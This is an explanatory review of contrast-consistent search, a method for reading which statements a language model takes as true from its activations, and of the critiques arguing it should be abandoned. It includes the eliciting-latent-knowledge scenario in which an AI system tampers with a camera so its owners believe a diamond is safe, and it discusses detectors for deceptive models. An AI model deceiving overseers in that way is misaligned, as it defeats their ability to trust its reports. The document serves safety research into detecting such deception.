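# The case for abandoning consistency-based unsupervised truth discovery

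## What label-free truth discovery tries to do

Label-free truth discovery is a line of AI safety research that tries to find out which statements a language model takes to be true by reading its internal activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a text. Nobody labels the training statements as true or false. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a feature that tracks truth should take opposite values on the two. CCS searches the activations for a feature that behaves this way.

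From 2023 on, critics argued that the search returns whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may be unrelated to the knowledge encoded in the model. Some concluded that the approach is unlikely to help make AI systems safe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model has encoded and uses, whether or not its outputs state it. The usual statement of the problem of eliciting it comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. A predictor inside the system takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever sequence has predicted footage that people would like.

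Some of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera still showing it on its pedestal. If the predictor forecasts that footage correctly, it must have represented the tampering somewhere, because the tampering is why the camera still shows the diamond. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get the answer that the predictor's calculations support.

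The obvious plan is to add a question-answering part, a "reporter", and train it on questions with known answers. But people can only supply reliable answers for simple situations, where the video and the actions reveal everything. Christiano and colleagues point out that two kinds of reporter would both get full marks on such questions. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give different answers only where the person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such cases. Labellers' mistakes even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

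In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalises this worry. In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check answers about those measurements. The reports do not include sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly, although a good model could infer it from the rest. The theorem states that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. It does not establish how often such training would produce a dishonest agent. It also does not directly rule out methods that read activations, such as CCS, because they draw on more than behaviour.

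### Why Burns wanted to avoid labels

Researchers usually extract information from a model's activations by training a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that takes the activations as input. To train a probe for truth, they would collect statements, have people label them true or false, and fit the probe to the labels. This works well on questions that people can answer.

Collin Burns's objection concerns claims that people cannot check. His companion post to the paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), imagines a future text predictor, "GPT-n", so good at forecasting things like next year's news articles that its model of the world surpasses any person's. Human evaluators cannot assess the complicated claims that such a system might make. Its developers could restrict it to claims that people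 can check, but it would then lose much of what makes it useful. If they instead reward it for claims that people find convincing, they will reward some false ones.

Burns also had a subtler worry about human labels. A feature like "what a human would say is true" helps a model trained on human text predict that text. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might represent roughly that and nothing more, while a much more capable model might also represent what the model itself takes to be true. The two features agree on any question that people label correctly, so a probe fitted to human labels could learn the human one, which is another form of the human simulator problem. Burns distrusted the model's own outputs for a similar reason, because a pretrained model's output is a prediction of what people would write.

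Burns also thought that a label-free method makes for a more informative experiment. If training uses no human judgement, questions that anyone can answer need not be fundamentally different, for the method, from questions that nobody can. Success on the easy questions is then some evidence about the hard ones, though he acknowledged that this evidence is limited because a superhuman model may contain features that today's models lack. He proposed using the search to produce a short list of candidates and further tests to pick among them, and did not claim that CCS could already separate the model's beliefs from human ones.

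Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still raise the concern about labels in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They cite findings that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate, and they expect the problem to grow as models take on work that people judge less reliably.

### How contrast-consistent search works

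Burns's argument for looking for truth in unlabelled activations was that networks learn features that help with their task, that the truth of a text helps to predict how it continues, and that networks often encode such features simply, as a direction in the space of activations (in effect, a weighted sum of them). Sentiment and grammar fit that description too, but truth also has a logical structure, which Burns and colleagues expected few other features to share.

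The procedure starts with a set of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, denoted *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. One of the two texts is true, and nobody has to record which. The answers can be any two mutually exclusive options, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

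The method next runs both texts through the model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and records the activations at the last token (the last word or word-fragment) of each. Burns and colleagues used the final layer by default. This gives each text a long list of numbers, φ(*x*⁺) or φ(*x*⁻).

The two lists differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The effect of the answer word could easily be much larger than the effect of truth, so normalisation is meant to remove it. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average. The two groups then have the same centre, and the hope is that most of the remaining difference within a pair comes from truth.

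The probe turns each normalised list into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here φ̃(*x*) is the normalised list, θ is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One reads *p*(*x*) as the probability that the text is true. Training consists in finding the θ and *b* that make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

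$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\right]^{2}$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^{+}),\; p(x^{-})\,\}^{2}$$

The consistency loss encourages negation-consistency, which means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals? No". These probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, which brings the total to 0.05. The method needs both terms because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, while a probe that outputs 0 for both halves has a confidence loss of 0 and a consistency loss of 1.

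The confidence loss is slightly lopsided. The outputs 0.8 and 0.1 miss adding up to one by the same amount as 0.9 and 0.2, but their confidence loss is 0.01 rather than 0.04. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call this an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrical version of the loss in their experiments. They also prove that features other than knowledge satisfy the losses equally well.

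After training, each question has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": *p*(*x*⁺) itself, and one minus *p*(*x*⁻). CCS averages them:

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x^{+}) + (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\right]$$

For the cat question this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes".

But swapping the two outputs, to 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", leaves both losses unchanged while lowering the averaged prediction to 0.15. Nothing in the training distinguishes a probe for "true" from a probe for "false", so it sorts the questions into two groups without labeling them.

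Burns and colleagues decided which group to call true by scoring both namings against the test set's correct answers and keeping the better one. They also sketched a way to decide without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so the statement "both are true" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This method assumes that the model evaluates compound statements as well as simple ones, and the paper doesn't test it. Later evaluations still used labels to choose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two directions for CCS, and Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC, the chance that a true item scores above a false one.

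The shortcut is probably not much of a practical obstacle. One bit of information would settle which of the probe's two outputs means "true", and a few statements that everybody agrees on could supply it, provided that the probe points the same way on easy and hard questions. But the shortcut does inflate the scores. A probe evaluated this way can never score below 50%, and even a coin-flipping classifier would average about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. Lawrence Chan, in a review posted beneath Burns's companion post, complained that the paper mentions the practice only briefly while repeatedly describing the method as using no labels. He thought a fairer comparison would lower the headline numbers significantly but that the results would generally hold up.

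### What researchers compare it with

The simplest baseline is zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer with the higher output probability. Models are often biased towards one answer word whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until the predictions split evenly between the two answers. An even split was the right target because their datasets were balanced.

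Contrast-pair PCA keeps the contrast pairs and normalisation from CCS but drops both losses. For each pair, it subtracts one normalised list of activations from the other. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and answers each question by which side of zero its difference falls on. The CCS paper introduced this method as "contrastive representation clustering". Farquhar and colleagues added k-means with two clusters, which divides data points into two groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its own group. Like CCS, both methods leave the groups unnamed, and researchers name them in the same way.

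Farquhar and colleagues used a random probe, a direction drawn by chance with no training, as a floor. They took the idea from Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), which urged future work to compare against it. Anything CCS learns has to show up as better performance than this floor. The ceiling is a labelled probe, which uses logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the activations of both halves of each pair together with the correct answers. A label-free linear method is very unlikely to beat it on the same data.

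### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all released between 2019 and 2022 and since superseded. Their ten datasets covered the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news articles and encyclopedia entries, whether one text implies or answers another, story endings, cause and effect, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for a small one that supplied 500, and split them 60 to 40 between training and testing. They phrased the prompt in about nine ways per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts. The mean excludes T0 because T0's training had included nine of the ten datasets.

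| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the calibrated outputs by four points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap between them and the labelled probe. T5 gained 12.7 points, while the other four models in that average had a mean gain of just under two points, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much between phrasings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for the calibrated outputs.

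People were surprised less by the four-point difference than by the fact that a method with no labels and no access to the model's outputs could compete at all. Several further experiments suggested that it had found something more general than a quirk of each dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. A single contrast pair was sometimes enough training data, though results then varied widely between datasets. CCS could also work when the model's outputs were of little use. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, gave it no masked word to fill in, and put the answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end. On the Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for an answer extracted from the outputs.

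The experiment closest to the original problem used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several questions with absurd answers before the real one (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon; the square root of banana is 42), hoping that the model would continue to answer incorrectly. Most of the models were barely affected, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

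This result is weaker than it looks, although it seemed to come closest to reading what a model knows when its statements are false. The paper reports in a footnote that a prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the added text rather than from the model imitating false answers. CCS was also robust only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% under the same prefix, nearly as far as the accuracy of the outputs did. The experiment supports the claim that some activations stay readable when the outputs are wrong, but it provides little evidence about a model that gives answers contrary to what it has encoded.

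The paper was still received warmly. Chan reported that the alignment team at OpenAI was very excited, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" Chan himself had expected the method to fail. Burns was more guarded than some of his readers. In his companion post, he lists things the paper does not show, including that the method can recover superhuman knowledge, catch a model that is actively deceiving people, or distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

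## The argument for dropping it, premise by premise

Critics raised their objections to CCS piecemeal over about a year. The fullest case came in December 2023 from a team at Google DeepMind, in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues and in a blunter post that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Neither sets the case out in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

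1. Many features besides a model's knowledge satisfy the consistency conditions.
2. What the search returns therefore depends on other factors, and in practice on which feature is most prominent in the activations.
3. The most prominent feature is often not truth, and without labels nobody sees the failure.
4. Further consistency conditions will not help, because simulated beliefs (a model's representation of what some character or group believes) satisfy them too.
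5. Researchers would do better to spend their effort elsewhere.

The DeepMind team argued for the first four premises. The fifth is a judgement about priorities. It mattered in practice because dozens of people had wanted to start research in this direction, according to the moderator who promoted the post.

### How the premises hang together

*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (Huben, 2022) gives an early version of premise 1. It describes a feature that could survive normalisation and still score very well on the CCS losses. Suppose a feature equals 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", except that it has the wrong sign 10% of the time. Its average over the "Yes" texts is 0.8. Subtracting that average turns each 1 into 0.2 and each −1 into −1.8, which leaves the signs unchanged. The same holds for the "No" texts, with the signs reversed. A probe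 based on the sign can therefore still separate most "Yes" texts from most "No" texts. It will give the two halves of most pairs opposite values and answer "Yes" to most questions, regardless of what is being asked. The later proof by Farquhar and colleagues extends the point to any way of sorting the questions into two groups.

If the losses do not favour knowledge, something else must determine which probe training produces. It could be the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, the optimisation method or the restriction to linear probes. Researchers call such influences inductive biases, which make a learning procedure prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these biases could favour knowledge, so CCS might work even if premises 1 and 2 are true. But the premises undermine the reason Burns and colleagues gave for expecting it to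 work. Whether it does becomes an empirical question about inductive biases, which Farquhar's team thinks are hard to trust on a problem like this one.

The main evidence for premise 3 is a set of experiments in which the DeepMind team planted a distractor in the text, such as a random word or a character's opinion, and found that label-free probes often tracked it. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in data that nobody has tampered with, and there is a decent case for optimism. Daniel Filan (2024), who interviewed Vikrant Varma about the paper for his podcast, suggested to him that most of what a sentence conveys is the claim it makes. Somebody who is wrong about whether cats are mammals is also more likely to say other false things, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict the rest of the text. Varma agreed that truth might well be the most prominent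 feature for simple statements, but he expected trouble with text from people who have a point of view, because it is then useful for a model to represent what that sort of person would say as well as what is true.

The claim that nobody sees the failure also needs qualifying. In the experiments, the team knew what it had planted, but real data might contain patterns that nobody has noticed. The post's example is a dataset whose questions all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". A modest set of easy questions with known answers would expose a probe that had learned such a pattern, because its accuracy on them would be close to 50%. The same check would miss a probe that tracks what people believe, just as it would miss the human simulator. So the unseen failures would mostly come from features that agree with truth wherever people can check, and simulated beliefs are the obvious candidates.

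Premise 4 is therefore the important one for anyone who hopes to improve on CCS. Filan had been an enthusiast, but he told Varma that he had never cared much about the literal method. He was attracted to the general strategy of adding conditions until only belief satisfies them all. For example, a probe that classifies both A and "A implies B" as true should also classify B as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect that richer conditions of this sort would rule out the crudest distractors. But a character's beliefs can be as consistent as a model's own knowledge, and features that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text. If those beliefs satisfy every condition, the conditions cannot distinguish them from the model's knowledge.

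Farquhar and colleagues present this as speculation, and their attempt to demonstrate it failed. They report in the post that they built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show CCS finding the beliefs of people who hold that stance. They got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They write that the hypothesis might have been wrong, but that the model might also have been too weak to pick up the pattern, or their code might have had a bug. Most of them still give the hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gives it 75%. They say they were more confident before the experiment, but these estimates are high after a test that did not support the hypothesis, and they rest mostly on the conceptual argument.

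Premise 5 is that continuing this research would take effort away from other work. A commenter asked the team why it had mostly used Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with no training as an assistant. One author replied that they would use the newer Gemini models if they did the project again, but that after the results so far, the effort had not seemed worth taking away from other work.

### Three things to drop

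Someone who concludes that the approach has failed could mean any of three things.

| What to drop | What it covers | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | The 2022 method, with its two losses and its linear probe | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Consistency-based probing | Any search of the activations for a feature that obeys rules of logic or probability | All five |
| Label-free elicitation | Any method that does without human judgements of which training statements are true | All five, plus a claim that labels do better |

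Dropping CCS doesn't require premise 4, since one could replace it with a better-designed search. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because if CCS reliably found truth in practice, few people would mind that its losses failed to guarantee it. Burns could accept this conclusion without giving up much. In his companion post he said he was more consistently excited about the broad intuitions than wedded to the details, and the intuition he put first was that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones.

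Dropping all consistency-based probing is a much bigger step, because premise 4 then has to hold for every condition anyone might propose. A proof about the CCS losses cannot establish that, though it could be established by a good reason to think that simulated beliefs and a model's own knowledge share all their logical properties.

Even that would not justify the most sweeping conclusion, because a label-free method could look for something other than consistency. In a 2024 talk about Farquhar and colleagues' work, Varma proposed using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts carry out its computations, to look for structural differences between truth and other features. He gave Filan two examples from the *Eliciting latent knowledge* report. A model might compute what is true before it computes what some character believes, in which case belief-like features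 in earlier layers would be better candidates. Or the computation that leads to truth might be shorter, because representing a character's belief takes the same steps plus others. Varma knew of no structural property that researchers could already rely on, but premises 1 to 4 give no reason to think that such a search must fail. To rule it out in favour of labels, a critic would have to show that labelled methods do better on the questions that matter most, where nobody can supply a correct label.

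### What the DeepMind authors concluded

In the post, Farquhar and colleagues are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. They are 70% confident that the wider family of unsupervised consistency-based methods won't be directly helpful either. They define this family as any method that starts from a property knowledge should have, defines it mathematically, and then searches for features that have it.

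The numbers come from a poll of five of the paper's six authors, who gave a single value where they mostly agreed and a range where they did not. They are the opinions of colleagues who had worked on the same project and seen the same disappointing results. The 70% also leaves a 30% chance that some method in the family will be directly helpful, which would be a respectable chance of success for a research project, so by itself it is weak support for premise 5. The estimate covers only direct helpfulness, and the paper allows that contrast pairs may remain useful for studying what goes on inside models.

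The authors' view deserves some weight because they had wanted CCS to work. They had spent a lot of time trying to use it to build a deception detector, which would flag differences between what a model says and the knowledge CCS recovers. They especially liked that CCS needed no labels. After the project, they returned to roughly the opinion they had held before CCS appeared. They thought a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and mostly agreed that partial solutions were hard but possible.

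"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" proves that probes for arbitrary features exist, but it does not prove that a linear probe of the kind CCS uses can represent them. A defender of CCS could object on that ground. The paper replies in a footnote that the burden of proof should lie with the proponents of CCS, since nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect these linear probes to find knowledge and not many other things as well.

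The burden of proof is a better argument against relying on CCS than against continuing to research it. A company that planned to use such a probe to catch a deceptive model should ask for a positive reason to trust it, because a detector that tracks the wrong feature gives false reassurance. But few new methods come with a proof that they will work, and researchers don't usually demand one when choosing what to study next.

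### What they ask of a successor

According to the paper, the developers of any later method that identifies knowledge by its properties should show that the features it finds are not also associated with properties other than knowledge, and that those features are specific to this particular agent's knowledge rather than to knowledge in general. The paper presents this as easier than solving the hardest form of the problem, but still difficult.

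Developers can start to address the first demand with ordinary experiments, by changing the prompt and measuring whether the probe's output changes too. The second is harder to test because researchers need cases where a model's knowledge differs from a simulated character's beliefs, and they need to know which is which. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, even when training a probe with labels.

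The DeepMind authors also list three results that would substantially change their minds. The first is evidence from inside the network that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. The second is a label-free loss with a strong conceptual reason to expect it to pick out the agent's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has recovered. This last point is one of their central disagreements with Burns and colleagues. They see no evidence that Burns's short list of candidates would include the agent's own knowledge, because a simulated character's knowledge could match human answers on most datasets just as well.

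### Critics who would carry on

None of these critics argues for giving up label-free elicitation altogether. Farquhar and colleagues end their paper by comparing the problem of singling out knowledge without labels to the problem of labelling what people cannot check. They write that the relative difficulty of the two "remains unclear". In the post, they suggest that labels are a good place to start in ordinary cases and that avoiding them matters most in the worst cases.

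Varma was also more hopeful about consistency than the 70% figure might suggest. He told Filan that combining consistency conditions with labels would probably work pretty well up to some point. Researchers would train a probe on both, watch for failures, and work on better labels wherever they found one, so that they never had to trust the probe far from the cases they had checked. He was pessimistic about using consistency alone to tell a model's beliefs from simulated ones, especially in more powerful models.

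Fabien Roger showed that many different linear probes reach similar accuracy, but he still called the research direction "interesting and promising" in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He objected that people had got carried away with the results. But he wrote this in March 2023, nine months before the DeepMind team published its distractor experiments, so he wasn't responding to them.

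Lawrence Chan's January 2024 review is a better guide to how a sympathetic reader saw the approach after the main criticisms had appeared. Chan agreed that CCS in its original form did not seem particularly promising for eliciting knowledge, and that it does not reliably find a robust truth direction. He still encouraged work in the area and thought Burns had made a strong case for studying more unsupervised approaches. He credited the CCS paper with showing that some truth-like feature is prominent on many simple datasets, and Burns with testing a simple idea when others were sceptical. He guessed that linear probes were unlikely to solve the hardest version of the problem, in which a method must work however a model stores its knowledge, but that they might still work on the models that training usually produces. He thought only experiments could settle how well. Chan cautioned that this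 was not his specialism, that he had spent about eight hours on the review, and that he had not had time to work through the DeepMind team's two proofs.

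## Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to give a statement and its negation opposite values. Farquhar and colleagues responded with two theorems about the CCS losses. Critics have mostly not challenged the proofs, which are short, but they dispute how much the theorems matter for the linear probes that CCS actually trains.

### A probe for any property

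Any yes-no property of the questions in a dataset can be written as a function *h*(*q*) that is 1 if question *q* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be that the correct answer is "Yes", that the question has an even number of letters, or that a coin tossed for that question landed heads. By Theorem 1, for every such property, some probe reports exactly that property and achieves the lowest possible CCS loss.

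The proof consists in building the probe. Let it output *h*(*q*) for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h*(*q*) for the "No" text. Then:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\,\right]^{2} = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,h(q),\; 1 - h(q)\,\}^{2} = 0$$

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\,\right] = h(q)$$

The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs add up to one. The confidence loss is zero because *h*(*q*) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two outputs must be 0. Both losses are squares and cannot fall below zero, which means that no other probe does better. The averaged prediction is *h*(*q*) itself. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get as close to zero loss as one likes.)

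Every possible set of answers to the questions, including the true one, has its own probe with zero loss. For 600 yes-no questions, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such sets.

The table illustrates this with four film reviews. Farquhar and colleagues took reviews, added a sentence giving the sentiment as "positive" or "negative", and then put an irrelevant word, "Banana" or "Shed", at the end. One probe in the table tracks the sentiment of the review, and the other tracks the last word. Each output cell lists the number for the "positive" text, then the number for the "negative" text.

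| Review | Last word | Sentiment probe: outputs | Sentiment probe: prediction | Last-word probe: outputs | Last-word probe: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Banana | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Criticism | Banana | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Praise | Shed | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Criticism | Shed | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 |

Under the original losses, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, as they did for the cat question. The outputs 0.1 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.02, made up of 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.01 for lack of confidence. Each probe produces each pair twice, so both probes have an average loss of 0.035, even though the sentiment probe gets all four reviews right and the last-word probe gets two, which is what guessing would achieve.

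### Turning one probe into another

Theorem 1 concerns perfect probes, and Theorem 2 shows that the same problem affects the imperfect ones that CCS training produces. For any probe *p* and any target classifier *g*, one can construct a new probe that has the same loss as *p* but answers every question as *g* does.

The construction goes through the questions one at a time. Where *p* already gives the answer that *g* gives, the new probe copies its outputs. Where the two disagree, the new probe replaces each output with one minus that output, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Three checks complete the proof:

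- The consistency loss depends on how far the sum of the two outputs is from one. Before the change the sum is 1.1, and afterwards it is 0.9. Squaring the gap gives 0.01 both times.
- The averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15. In general it becomes one minus what it was, so the answer flips.
- The confidence loss has to stay the same too, and here the original version causes trouble. It looks only at the smaller output, which drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

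This is why Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for a symmetrised confidence loss:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{\,p(x^{+}),\; p(x^{-}),\; 1 - p(x^{+}),\; 1 - p(x^{-})\,\}^{2}$$

It measures the distance from the nearest extreme, 0 or 1. Replacing each output with one minus itself only reorders the four numbers in the braces, so their minimum stays at 0.1.

The correction also removes the downward bias of the original loss. If a probe must give the same output *k* to every text, the original losses add up to (2*k* − 1)² + *k*², which is smallest at *k* = 0.4. With the symmetrised version, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same loss.

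The theorem does not depend on this change to the method, because a different construction works for the original loss. This construction swaps the two outputs wherever *p* and *g* disagree, instead of subtracting each output from one. As in the cat example, a swap flips the answer and leaves both original losses unchanged.

Both constructions work question by question, which is possible because the CCS loss is a sum over contrast pairs. The loss penalizes inconsistency within a pair but does not compare one pair with another. If a probe answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to "Are cats animals?", the contradiction does not increase the loss. A method could link questions, as internal coherence maximization does by preferring answers that a pretrained model can predict from one another.

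CCS links questions only by applying the same weights θ and the same constant *b* to all of them. Any argument for CCS must therefore depend on that restriction and on how training chooses the weights.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems allow a probe to be any function from texts to numbers, but a linear probe might be unable to express the constructed functions, and training might never arrive at them. This is the best reply to premise 1, and it has some force. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the usual reason for preferring linear probes, which is that their lower expressive power makes them more likely to rely on features the model encodes explicitly. Few people would expect a language model to encode the result of a coin toss it never saw.

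On a small training set, though, a linear probe is much less restricted than it sounds. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that researchers often have fewer samples than the activations have dimensions. Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B, for example, represents each token in each layer with 5,120 numbers, while 600 contrast pairs contain only 1,200 texts. With more dimensions than samples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of answers to the training questions and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

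The exception is a set that gives every question the same answer. Normalisation gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average probe score before the sigmoid, so the scores can't all be positive for one group and negative for the other.

However, a probe that has memorised coin tosses will not generalise to new questions. It has no feature to read there, so it should stop giving the two halves of a pair opposite values. Researchers can check this without labels by measuring the loss on new questions. This check rules out most of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities. Those that remain are properties that the model encodes in a form that a linear probe can combine with the answer word. They include the ones that worry the critics, such as somebody's opinion.

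Which of the survivors a search finds is a matter of inductive bias. Schouten and Bloem worked out one part of that bias. The confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 or 1, and for a weight vector of a given length, outputs are most extreme along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore pulls the probe towards high-variance directions whether or not they have anything to do with truth. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with this loss alone, the probes had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the single direction of greatest variance. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

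They think the method's tendency to find prominent features often helps, because people who write contrast pairs try to make the two halves differ in only one respect, so the intended feature is often among the most prominent. But the method still favors prominent features when the intended one isn't among them.

Schouten and Bloem also ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, another 2023 model, from 30 random starting points per dataset. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy at the answer word was 99% with no measurable spread. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, although every run used the same data and loss. They attribute such results to datasets that fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. So the bias reliably determines the result when the data is clean, but with messier data the result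 can depend on the random starting point.

### The exclusive-or dispute

The reply about linear probes was debated in the comments under the DeepMind post. Farquhar's team had reported that CCS sometimes learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed". Sam Marks thought this should have been impossible, and the exchange led to his *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

A probe that gives a high number to every text ending in "Banana" gives the same number to both halves of a pair, so its consistency loss is 1, the maximum. The last-word probe in the table instead gives a high number to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low number to the other two combinations. It computes the exclusive-or of two statements, that the answer word is "negative" and that the last word is "Banana", so its output is high when exactly one of them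 is true.

A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from one direction for the answer word and another for the last word. If each word shifts the probe's score by a fixed amount, then the scores for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" have the same total as the scores for "positive, Shed" and "negative, Banana". But for an exclusive-or, the first two scores must be above zero and the other two below it, so the totals can't match. The activations must therefore contain a further direction that tracks the exclusive-or.

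Normalisation makes the requirement stricter, because it removes the answer word. A simplified model of the activations makes it easier to see what is left. Let *a* be +1 if the answer word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let *s* be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let *d* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product of two such numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so it carries the same information as their exclusive-or. Suppose the activations are a sum of directions, one for each of these quantities:

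$$\phi(x) = \mathbf{c} + a\,\mathbf{u} + s\,\mathbf{v} + d\,\mathbf{m} + as\,\mathbf{t} + ad\,\mathbf{w}$$

If the four combinations of review and last word are equally common, the "positive" texts have the average **c** + **u** and the "negative" texts have the average **c** − **u**. Subtracting these averages removes the answer word. Within a pair, *s* and *d* are the same for both halves, so the difference between the halves is:

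$$\tilde{\phi}(x^{+}) - \tilde{\phi}(x^{-}) = 2s\,\mathbf{t} + 2d\,\mathbf{w}$$

The direction **m**, which marks "Banana" texts, has cancelled out. The distractor remains only in **w**, the direction for the exclusive-or of answer word and last word. If the model has no such direction, CCS cannot learn the distractor in a way that generalizes to new reviews.

The same is true of the review's sentiment. It survives only through **t**, because the text "this review is positive" is true when the answer word and the sentiment agree, which is again the product of two features. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind authors, made this point in a discussion of better normalisation. A procedure that removed the answer word and every combination of it with something else would remove the sentiment along with the distractor. Removing only the distractor would require knowing which combination it was.

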